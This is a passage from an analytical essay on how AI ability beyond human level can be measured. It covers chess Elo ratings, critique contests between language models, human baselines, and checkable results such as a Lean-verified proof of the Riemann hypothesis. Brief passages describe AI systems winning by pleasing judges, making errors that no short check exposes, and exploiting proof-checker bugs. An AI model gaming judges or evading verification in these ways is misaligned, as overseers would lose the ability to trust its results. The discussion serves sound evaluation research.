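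Language models have quickly saturated tests of mathematics. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021 lasted about three years before a language model scored above 90%. A set of competition problems from the same year lasted until December 2024, when a model scored almost perfectly. At its release, Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 edition of an American school competition. Newer tests use research-level problems that take experts hours or days to solve, and mathematicians needed months to write a few hundred of them.

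Harder questions postpone saturation, but someone has to write them and know the answers. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) concluded that no existing approach was entirely satisfactory for a task on which an AI outperforms humanity's collective efforts.

### What a contest reveals

Nobody measures chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The programs play games, and testers turn the results into Elo ratings, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

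1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each expect to score 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

The formula can estimate the gap between two players well if both score points, but it is much less informative when one always wins. Suppose a chess engine beats a grandmaster 100 times in a row. If its chance of winning each game were p, the chance of this run would be p^100, which is less than 5% whenever p is below 0.9705. An expected score of 0.9705 corresponds to a rating lead of about 607 points, so this is a 95% lower bound on the engine's lead.

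The games show that the engine is stronger than the grandmaster, but they provide no upper bound on its lead. An engine 1,000 points ahead would probably win all 100 games, and so would one 10,000 points ahead. Playing more games would raise the lower bound slowly, to only about 1,009 points after 1,000 wins in a row.

A handicap can make the contest informative again. If the engine starts without a knight and the games become even, the gap between those two players is worth about a knight. But the engine may play differently without the knight, and most human work has no agreed way to handicap the stronger side.

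### Extending the scale beyond people

Engines can also play each other. Suppose engine B scores 0.76 against a strong human, engine C scores 0.76 against B, and engine D scores 0.76 against C. Each step is worth 200 rating points, so D is about 600 points above the human, even if it has never played a person. In every match, the weaker side still wins or draws some games.

Matches against people were still useful for measuring chess programs for some years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Manheim says contests between engines showed that programs did not become vastly better than the best humans for about a decade, but matches against people are more direct evidence of this. Three matches in 2002 and 2003 ended in draws, and programs running on ordinary computers then won decisively in 2005 and 2006. In the last major match, in 2006, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost.

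Since then, testers have extended the scale without human players. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* lists each year's best engine in the ratings of CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines. The top rating rose from 2921 in 2006 to 3506 in 2021. By the formula, the best engine of 2021 would score about 97% against the best engine of 2006. The largest one-year rise was 87 points, which gives the newer engine an expected score of only 62%, so each year's leader was still a useful opponent for the next.

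The method can detect differences that no grandmaster would notice. In 2026, the Stockfish team, which develops one of the strongest engines, measured a gain of up to 44 points for Stockfish 19 over Stockfish 18. A 44-point gain means an expected score of about 56% for the newer version. Both versions are so much stronger than people that games against grandmasters could hardly show which was better.

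Ratings measure the distance between engines and people much less reliably. Magnus Carlsen was the top-rated human in December 2026 with 2804 points, only 12 more than Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (Pohl, 2026) rates a January 2026 version of Stockfish at 3876. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 in two chess variants that shuffle the starting positions of some pieces.

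| Player | Rating | Games behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen | 2804 | Standard chess against people |
| Stockfish, January 2026 version | 3876 | Standard chess against engines, with lopsided openings |
| Stockfish 18 | 3829 | Chess324, a variant, against engines |
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 | Fischer random chess, another variant, against engines |

The January version's rating is 1,072 points higher than Carlsen's. If that were a real Elo difference, Carlsen would score about one point in 480 games. But the two ratings come from separate pools of players. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone in one pool would not change any prediction within it. Pohl set the level of his list by fixing an earlier version of Stockfish at 3854. He calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings for engines no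 longer exist. The two ratings of Stockfish 18 differ by 264 points.

Even the gaps between engines depend on how testers score the games. In Pohl's tournament, 16 programs played 1,000 games against each opponent, 120,000 games in all. Top engines draw very often, so he started the games from positions that favour White. White won 49.7% of the games, Black won 0.8% and the rest were drawn. When he scored each game separately, the top engine was 209 points above the bottom one. When he scored the same games in pairs, treating each pair as a single contest, the gap grew to 519 points. The order of the engines hardly changed.

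Matches between chess engines therefore show clearly which of two engines is further above humans, but much less clearly how far above humans they are. Even the ranking assumes that the engines don't beat each other in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, as some players do in Go. Contests can also saturate. If perfect play leads to a draw, two engines that never make a losing mistake will draw every game against each other, even if one is much better at punishing other players' mistakes.

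The scale can measure ability beyond the human level only because the rules of chess determine who has won. A player who gives checkmate wins, whatever a grandmaster thinks of the moves. In a contest between two essays, two diagnoses or two economic policies, someone usually has to choose the winner. A human judge may make the same mistakes as the people who write answer keys. Marro and colleagues mention that AI judges tend to prefer longer answers and to be influenced by the order in which the answers appear. An AI that kept winning such contests might only be better at pleasing the judge.

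### Models that set and attack each other's questions

Marro and colleagues tried to build a contest for subjects that have correct answers but no rules that pick the winner. They designed it for what they call the post-comprehension regime, in which humans can no longer set discriminating questions for AI or verify the answers in full. At least one of four conditions holds in this regime:

- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
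- Nobody has a trusted answer key, because people can't in practice check even an answer that a model proposes.
- People can't judge a whole answer.
- People can't label questions by difficulty, because they can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

Tools can help with some of this. Computers can check formal proofs, for example, but someone must still make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means.

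The proposal depends on the fact that checking a claim of a particular error can be easier than checking a whole answer. Nobody may have time to check every step of a 50-page proof, but if a critic says that line 12 does not follow from line 11, a mathematician can often check just that step. Marro and colleagues call this kind of evidence a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failed test of a program or a slip in the algebra.

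They call an answer "critique-resilient" if a given set of critics can't produce a witness against it that a judge upholds within a fixed budget of effort. The contest then works as follows:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer.
2. The other models attack both. If the judges uphold any objection to the question or to the author's answer, the question is dropped.
3. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, the author wins.
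4. The author either accepts the answer, in which case the answering model wins, or claims that it has a specific fault. The two models may then debate the claim.
5. A panel of other models judges the claim. If the panel is unanimous, its verdict stands, and otherwise the claim goes to people. The author wins if the judges uphold the claim, and the answering model wins if they reject it.

A model that sets a question must also give an answer that survives scrutiny, so it can't win by setting impossible questions. An answer can also lose because it is too obscure to check, for instance if it leaves out a crucial step. This rule stops a model from winning with impressive nonsense, but a correct proof also loses if the judges can't follow it. A Power that couldn't break its reasoning into steps small enough for the judges to follow would get a lower rating than it deserved.

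Marro and colleagues turn the results into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for contests of which Elo is a special case. The chance that a model's answer survives is

1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

- β (beta) is the strength of the model that answers.
- α (alpha) is the strength of the model that wrote the question, which includes its skill at finding errors in other models' answers.
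- δ (delta) is the amount by which this question is harder or easier than the author's usual ones.

For example, if the answering model's strength exceeds the question's difficulty, α + δ, by 2, the answer has an 88% chance of surviving. The statistical fit finds the values that best explain all the results, so nobody has to say in advance which questions are hard. The fit can't measure question-writing and criticism separately, because when an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed an error.

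### Results from eight models

Marro and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with eight language models. Four were among the strongest available when the experiment began: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. The others were Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4, GPT-4o and the much older GPT-3.5. The researchers asked each model to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, allowing up to five attempts to produce a valid one. The four strongest models succeeded in all 44 areas, and GPT-3.5 succeeded in eight.

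The design allowed for 352 questions, each answered by the seven other models, making 2,464 pairs of a question and an answering model. The question was valid in 1,897 of these pairs. The answering model won 1,226 of those, and the question's author won 671.

The ratings look sensible. The four strongest models formed a group at the top, followed by Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 last. The models ranked similarly on three mathematics competitions with human-written questions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. When the researchers fitted the ratings to some of the questions and used them to predict results on the others, they were right 92% of the time. Always predicting the more common result would have been right 65% of the time.

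They also tested whether a weak judge could rank much stronger models. Nobody can yet test this with people judging vastly superhuman systems, so they used weak models in place of the human judges. The ranking of the eight models stayed almost the same whichever model judged, including GPT-3.5, with rank correlations of about 0.98 or higher. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The panel had agreed unanimously on most of the claims about answers and passed only 44 to people. If the weak models replaced people only on those 44 claims, even bad verdicts could have had little effect on the ranking.

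A further check compared how well eight models answer questions with how well they criticise answers, using a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to judge correctness. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, but 95% of its critiques were sound. For each of the eight models, between 88% and 96% of critiques were sound. This supports the idea that finding fault is easier than answering. But when most verdicts are the same, a critic can easily agree with GPT-5.4 most of the time, so these percentages don't show how many real errors a weak critic would miss.

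The questions were within human comprehension. One published example was to find the singular points of a curve, and another was to find the entropy of a well-known transformation. Both could appear in a university course. The experiment had to use such questions so that people could check whether the method worked. It therefore shows the method working on questions where ordinary marking would also have worked.

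The questions were also too easy for the best models, even though models had written them. GPT-5.4 judged that each of the top four answered about 97% to 99% of them correctly. Stronger models may write harder questions for each other, but the experiment does not show that they will do so fast enough to keep the test useful.

### When no critic finds an error

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues measured part of this problem by looking for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that could not both be right. GPT-5.4 found 160 such pairs among 3,779, or about 4%. The conflict rate was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from two of the top four models.

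They interpret this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. That may be true, but models with similar training may also give the same wrong answer, in which case their answers don't conflict. If the critics share the mistake too, the answer survives and the model's rating goes up. The shared answer key has the same problem, except that the mistake comes from the people who wrote it rather than from other models. An advantage of the method is that researchers can correct the ratings later by having stronger critics check old answers.

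In many subjects, no short proof can show that an answer is wrong. An essay can be dull without containing a false sentence, and a forecast about the next thirty years may have no flaw that anyone can identify today. Marro and colleagues exclude subjective questions and some claims that something exists when no example is given. They leave open whether the method could work for ethics or policy. They also recognise the danger that a model might learn to make errors that no short check can expose.

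Where it works, the method can rank AI systems against each other. No people answered the questions, so the ratings don't show whether any of the models was above humans. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same questions to people, and decide which people to test and under what conditions.

### Which humans, and under what conditions

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test as an AI. Researchers have often called systems superhuman for beating a poor baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) examined programs that play old video games. The usual scale set random play at 0% and the play of a human who was roughly a beginner at 100%. On that scale, a well-known program called Rainbow had a median score of 200%, which looks superhuman, but the median for human world records was about 4,400%.

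Language tests had similar problems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that flaws in the data, the scoring and the comparisons with people favoured the machines. It concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman at understanding language, but that the existing tests could not show that humans were still better either.

Comparisons between models and people still often lacked basic information in 2026. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without stating how many people had taken the test. Only one mentioned a time limit.

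They then measured how much such details matter by giving 960 questions from ten of these tests to 153 people and comparing their scores with those of 20 models. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, they got 67% right, and 13 of the models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted, they got 81% right, and only six of the same 20 models beat them on the same questions.

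Kang and colleagues recommend the second arrangement as a standard, with the same questions, answer options and scoring for people and models. Answer options affect the comparison, since restoring the original multiple-choice options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points. They don't regard human scores under this standard as the limit of what people can do. Some pictures contained details too small to see on the screen, and people could not zoom in. A model that outscores people on those questions may have better access to the picture without understanding it better.

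*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also asks for humans and AIs to be tested under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. It proposes comparing AIs with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. This baseline is reasonable for testing whether an AI has the general abilities of an ordinary adult, but poor for testing whether it exceeds the best humans, because very few people in such a sample could design a drug or prove a new theorem.

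Tests of dangerous specialist knowledge usually compare the AI with experts. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took the human test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what they were paid. Pay matters because bored experts may do far worse than they could. Developers should also report the statistical uncertainty in the human score and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. If a human comparison would be inappropriate, they should explain why and may use expert judgement or the scores of earlier models instead.

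*TasteVal*, which compares models and researchers at choosing experiments, shows what a careful expert baseline involves. The organisers recruited people with research experience related to their problem and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt served as the baseline.

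The best human attempt is a higher standard than the average one, but how much higher depends on how many people try. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of three will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. TasteVal had about three people per problem. A model that beats all three has done better than a typical expert, but the best researcher in the field might still beat it.

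## Results that people could not find but can check

The choice of people to compare an AI with matters much less when everyone has already failed at the task. If an AI settles a question that experts have worked on for decades, and any careful person or simple program can confirm the answer, the AI has done something nobody managed before. Checkers don't have to follow the AI's reasoning or trust it. This is the strongest evidence of superior ability, but it is available only where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

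### Finding and checking

Factoring is a simple example. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 89 × 97 is right. The gap between finding and checking grows with the size of the number, though nobody has proved that factoring has to be this hard. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number with the equivalent of about 2,700 years of work by one processor core, and a laptop can multiply the two factors in an instant.

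If a machine could factor 600-digit numbers, people could confirm its answers without knowing how it found them, but they would still know little about its intelligence. A large enough quantum computer could do this using a method Peter Shor published in 1994, and it might be useless at everything else. A correct answer shows that the machine had some way of getting it, which could be intelligence, unusual hardware or somebody else's idea.

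Formal proof extends this kind of checking to all of mathematics. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, repeats David Hilbert's definition of a proof from about a hundred years ago. A proof is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". A short program can check such a list line by line, wherever the list came from.

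*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that proofs in this form are too long for people to write out or check by hand, so mathematicians use software. The most popular system is Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Mathematicians have already used such systems to confirm the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

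People still have to read the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that no whole numbers above zero satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version allows a, b and c to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the faulty version as a statement, though nobody could prove it.

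The reverse mistake, proving something weaker than the theorem people have in mind, is easier to miss. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that its models had worked for about three hours on each result. By Xena's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. For some theorems, the statement alone takes a lot of reading. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions.

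### How far a weak checker can reach

Some true statements have no known short proof. Suppose a powerful machine claims that White can force a win from a certain position in a board game. A written proof would have to give White's answer to every possible sequence of Black's moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the machine can still convince a much weaker machine by answering its random questions.

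The theorem is IP = PSPACE. PSPACE covers the problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. IP is the class of problems with an interactive proof, which is a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has little time but can choose its questions at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, while any prover has only a very small chance of convincing it of a false one.

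The theorem covers who wins a game on an n-by-n board if the rules limit the number of moves to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Without such a limit, chess on an n-by-n board is probably outside PSPACE.

The central technique is the sum-check protocol, which a small example can illustrate. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula x + y − xy equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The prover claims that the formula's values over the four combinations of x and y add up to 3. The example assumes that the verifier has no time to add up four numbers.

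1. The prover adds up the values over y only, leaves x open, and sends the result, x + 1.
2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as the prover asserted.
3. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 5 + 1 = 6. The original formula becomes 5 + y − 5y, or 5 − 4y, so the values of 5 − 4y for y = 0 and y = 1 should add up to 6.
4. The prover sends 5 − 4y, and the verifier checks that 5 + 1 = 6.
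5. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 2, and works out the original formula once for itself. It gets 5 + 2 − 10 = −3. The prover's 5 − 4y also gives −3, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 4. It can't send x + 1, which adds up to 3, so it sends another formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these cross at x = 0. When the verifier picks x = 5, the false formula gives 11 instead of 6, and the prover has to defend a second false total. It might send 5 + y, since 5 + 6 = 11. If the verifier then picks y = 2, this formula gives 7, but the verifier's own calculation gives −3, which exposes the lie. The prover escapes only if the verifier picks a point where the false line crosses the true one. If the verifier chooses at random from a million numbers each time, the chance of this over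 both rounds is at most about two in a million.

Each additional variable doubles the number of values in the sum but adds only one round. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10^30 values, far too many for any computer to add up, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. To apply the method to games, mathematicians turn "White has a winning move" into formulas like x + y − xy. They turn "whatever Black replies" into multiplication, which gives 1 only if every factor is 1. An extra step keeps the formulas short enough to send.

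At the end, the verifier is almost certain that White can win but doesn't know how, and would probably lose if it had to play. People could therefore know that a Power was right about something even if they could never follow its reasoning. But the honest prover may need an astronomical amount of computing to answer the questions, so the theorem doesn't show that any real machine could supply the answers. The theorem also requires an exact formula as a starting point.

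In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved a theorem that requires much less work from the prover. In their setup, two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Suppose that people could in principle settle a question through a long written procedure, with some steps that need human judgement. One AI carries out the procedure and presents the result. The other may dispute any step, and the judge examines only that step. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest AI does only moderately more work than the procedure itself takes, even if its opponent has vastly more computing power, and the number of judgements the human has to make does not grow with the length of the procedure.

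The theorem applies only if people can write the procedure down, the procedure is short enough for the honest AI to carry out, and the judge is right about single steps. Where human judgements vary, the outcome also must not be too sensitive to them, because the work increases with the square of this sensitivity. If the chance that a reviewer approves each step shifts by one percentage point, for example, the chance of the final verdict must shift by only a few points. The theorem doesn't cover conclusions that an AI reaches through an insight no such procedure captures.

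Marro and colleagues ran a critique contest between language models in which judges also check only the disputed step, but the contest has no such guarantee.

### An exam that the AI sets

In early 2026 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI*, a blog post about artificial superintelligence, proposed turning testing around. People test children, animals and AIs with questions that they can answer themselves, so a superintelligence should be able to write a test for people. "AI's First Exam" had three conditions:

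1. People can't answer the questions, even experts with search engines, spreadsheets and other language models.
2. People can easily understand and verify the answers once they see them.
3. The AI has the answer key.

The post concluded that any AI able to write such a test is obviously superintelligent, but anyone can pose a puzzle built around a secret answer. A schoolchild with a laptop could generate two 400-digit primes, multiply them and challenge others to find the factors. That puzzle meets all three conditions. On 23 February the author added a fourth condition, that the AI must be able to solve its own test without the answer key, which the schoolchild could not do.

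A reader similarly suggested that a different AI or a fresh copy of the same one should be able to solve the problem. A different AI is the safer choice because copies of a model have the same habits. One copy might guess another's secret word only because it would have picked the same word.

The author gave the original three conditions to two leading models of the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both acknowledged that they weren't superintelligent, then resorted to secrets. Gemini asked people to find a particular 20-word sentence about AI. The first letters of its words had to spell out part of a remark by Alan Turing, its Scrabble value had to be 204, and the numeric codes of its characters had to add up to 14,048. Many other sentences may meet these requirements, so a person who found one could not know whether it was Gemini's. Gemini's own answer also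 failed the last requirement, because its opening capital M makes the codes add up to 14,016.

Opus failed more openly, eventually concluding that the exam had failed. It listed ten six-letter words, beginning with ANCHOR and BLIGHT, and asked for the rule behind them. Its answer was that the consonants of each word appear in alphabetical order, but it then noticed that this fails for ANCHOR. A solver could have correctly pointed out that none of the ten words repeats a letter, but that was not the rule Opus gave. For another question, about how many of the first 200 primes have a certain property when spelled out in English, Opus could give only a rough estimate, although a short program would give the exact number.

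Meeting all four conditions doesn't show that a system is superintelligent. A system with a large quantum computer could pass by setting factoring problems and solving them without a key. A superintelligence might also fail, if people could not verify its best discoveries. The exam is better at finding particular abilities that people lack. The post's example of a good question was an unproved conjecture in mathematics, and AI systems were settling famous conjectures within a few months of the post.

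### Three results before the Riemann hypothesis

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can grow only very slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. They had to read and understand it, as in traditional proof checking.

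The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much easier to check. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to another point. It says that if a certain quantity calculated from a map's derivatives is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed by July 2026 that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it requires only calculating the quantity and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, so that no map could undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. This comes close to the ideal case, since experts had failed to find the example for more than eighty years and a computer algebra program can check it.

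In September an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question, open for roughly ninety years, was whether smooth motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In this proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite within a finite time.

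*Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises how groups of agents tried different versions of the problem while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passed insights between them. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They proposed a solution after 88 hours, and putting it into Lean and checking it took 17 more. The first 88 hours amount to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. It would therefore be fair to compare the agents with a whole field of research over many years, and they outperformed that as well.

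Checking that the proof is correct doesn't show where its ideas came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and questioned whether their private Codex sessions had informed OpenAI's work. OpenAI denies this. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown with no outside force.

Alvaro Lozano-Robledo made a similar complaint about some examples that Claude had found in number theory. He objected that someone else had to reverse-engineer them to show that they exploited other mathematicians' work (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, a mathematician's account on a social network). Mathematicians also build on each other's work, but a result is weaker evidence of an AI's ability if its hardest idea came from someone else.

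### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the hypothesis Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859. Aaronson (2026) gives an informal version of the Riemann hypothesis in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others. Under the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the average for this random model by not much more than the square root of n, which is about the difference expected if the primes were random. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, about 130 fewer than the model's average, and the square root of a million is 1,000. Mathematicians had confirmed the pattern for enormous ranges of numbers but could not prove that it holds for all numbers.

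The proof was a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and Alpöge released no conventional paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the library contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Someone who read a line every second without stopping would need more than six months to read it all.

Mathematicians could nevertheless confirm the proof within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November under four criteria that Xena had published eight days before the announcement:

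1. The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have slipped in an easier one.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
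4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The fourth check is important because Lean has had bugs. Aaronson mentioned past kernel errors that allowed a proof of 0 = 1, and thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. A false proof would have had to pass every checker, including two with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. The checkers also worked on an exported copy that could not run code hidden in the original. Aaronson observed that mathematicians had retracted several AI results without Lean proofs, but none with one.

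Nobody had been able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis in 167 years, but anyone with a powerful computer can now check the proof in minutes. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland timed one of the independent checkers at three and a quarter minutes on such a machine.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that both versions passed all his checks. The checks also confirmed a more general theorem, which covers primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is four more than the last.

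### What Alpöge and Claude contributed

Alpöge is a number theorist who had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. His announcement gives the fullest account of the collaboration, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

Alpöge chose the problem and the starting point. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for simpler, finite number systems long ago. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses polynomials with zeros repeated many times at the same point, as (x − 1)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 1. This repetition, called multiplicity, has no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he directed the search toward the corresponding situation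 in the real problem.

Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry information from one highly symmetrical function to another. Alpöge presents this as the decisive step. Claude also suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The later parts of the argument used mathematics outside his expertise, and according to Maier he said openly that he had not yet mastered large parts of it.

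This is the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, and nobody has repeated the work under controlled conditions. A useful test would be to have the same model work with other mathematicians, or alone, and see how far it got. His account is still good evidence of Claude's contribution, because he had wanted to solve this problem himself since childhood and had every reason to claim the best ideas as his own.

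### Two readings of the evidence

Yudkowsky regards the proof as a warning. He wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that over three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other challenge as an advance sign of dangerously capable AI. After the earlier results, someone could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. There are hundreds of well-known open problems, so a system with a few unusual strengths might solve several and look far more capable than it was. This objection is much weaker for a problem that people named in advance.

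He also expects the methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, which he thinks includes AI research. He compared the result to a company producing a huge quantity of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is not weapons-grade, though the same process might soon produce uranium that is. The fact that people named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign supports his first point better than this one, because they could have been wrong about what it would be a sign of. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but lacked the general intelligence that people had once expected such a program to have.

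In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the result amazing but argues that an exceptional mathematician guided the whole process and that current AI could not have done it alone. He adds that the method depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people had formalised over many years, and that medicine and business have nothing like them.

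Marcus is right that Alpöge's guidance was important, and the people who ran the Navier–Stokes project also chose the problem and designed the search. But choosing an approach contributes much more than choosing a famous problem, since every number theorist already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. The two projects differ in this respect, because the Navier–Stokes agents explored many approaches themselves, and nobody had Alpöge's role as far as OpenAI's account shows. Marcus's statement that AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone is a reasonable guess, and Alpöge says he could not have completed this proof alone either.

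Yudkowsky and Marcus both think that the methods work best where people or programs can test the results, but they disagree about how much of the world can be tested this way. The 2026 results can't settle this, because they all come from mathematics. The nearest evidence comes from AI research, where TasteVal found that a model chose experiments better than human researchers did on problems with easily checked results.

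Good evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, in late 2026, AI systems working with a mathematician or in very large groups could prove theorems beyond anything people had achieved without them. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) had already stated in October that language models were solving hard problems that humans could not. "Had not" would be more accurate, because people might eventually have succeeded. Mowshowitz mentions that Alessandro Masullo was working on a 940-page attempt at the Riemann hypothesis without Claude's proof, though Masullo himself said his attempt had many problems and was far from ready.

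The results also set a lower limit on the systems' ability, but they don't measure how far it exceeds people's. The rarity-based IQ scale can't measure this either, because it stops where no person can match the AI. A checkable result can, however, reveal an ability that neither outside observers nor the system's own answers had indicated. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, although Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their forecasts often. When someone asked Claude for the chance that such an effort would succeed within a 40-day period, it answered 0.05%.

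None of this makes Claude a Power. In the days after the announcement, though, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end, and in that respect it resembled a Power's reasoning. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses in place of the hardest parts. But people may only have needed more time. The Lean proof became more than two hundred times shorter within a week, and Alpöge expects further simplifications. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. If they succeed, they will have understood a proof that people could not find.

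## Whether tests can show that an AI is not superhuman

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that Claude could produce it when working with a mathematician. If their six weeks of work had ended without a proof, observers would have learned much less, because the same model might have succeeded with a different starting idea or another month. Similarly, success on any AI test establishes a lower bound on ability, since the system can do at least that much. An upper bound on what a system can do is much harder to establish, because a failure shows only that this system failed at this task with the testers' elicitation (their prompts, tools, training and effort).

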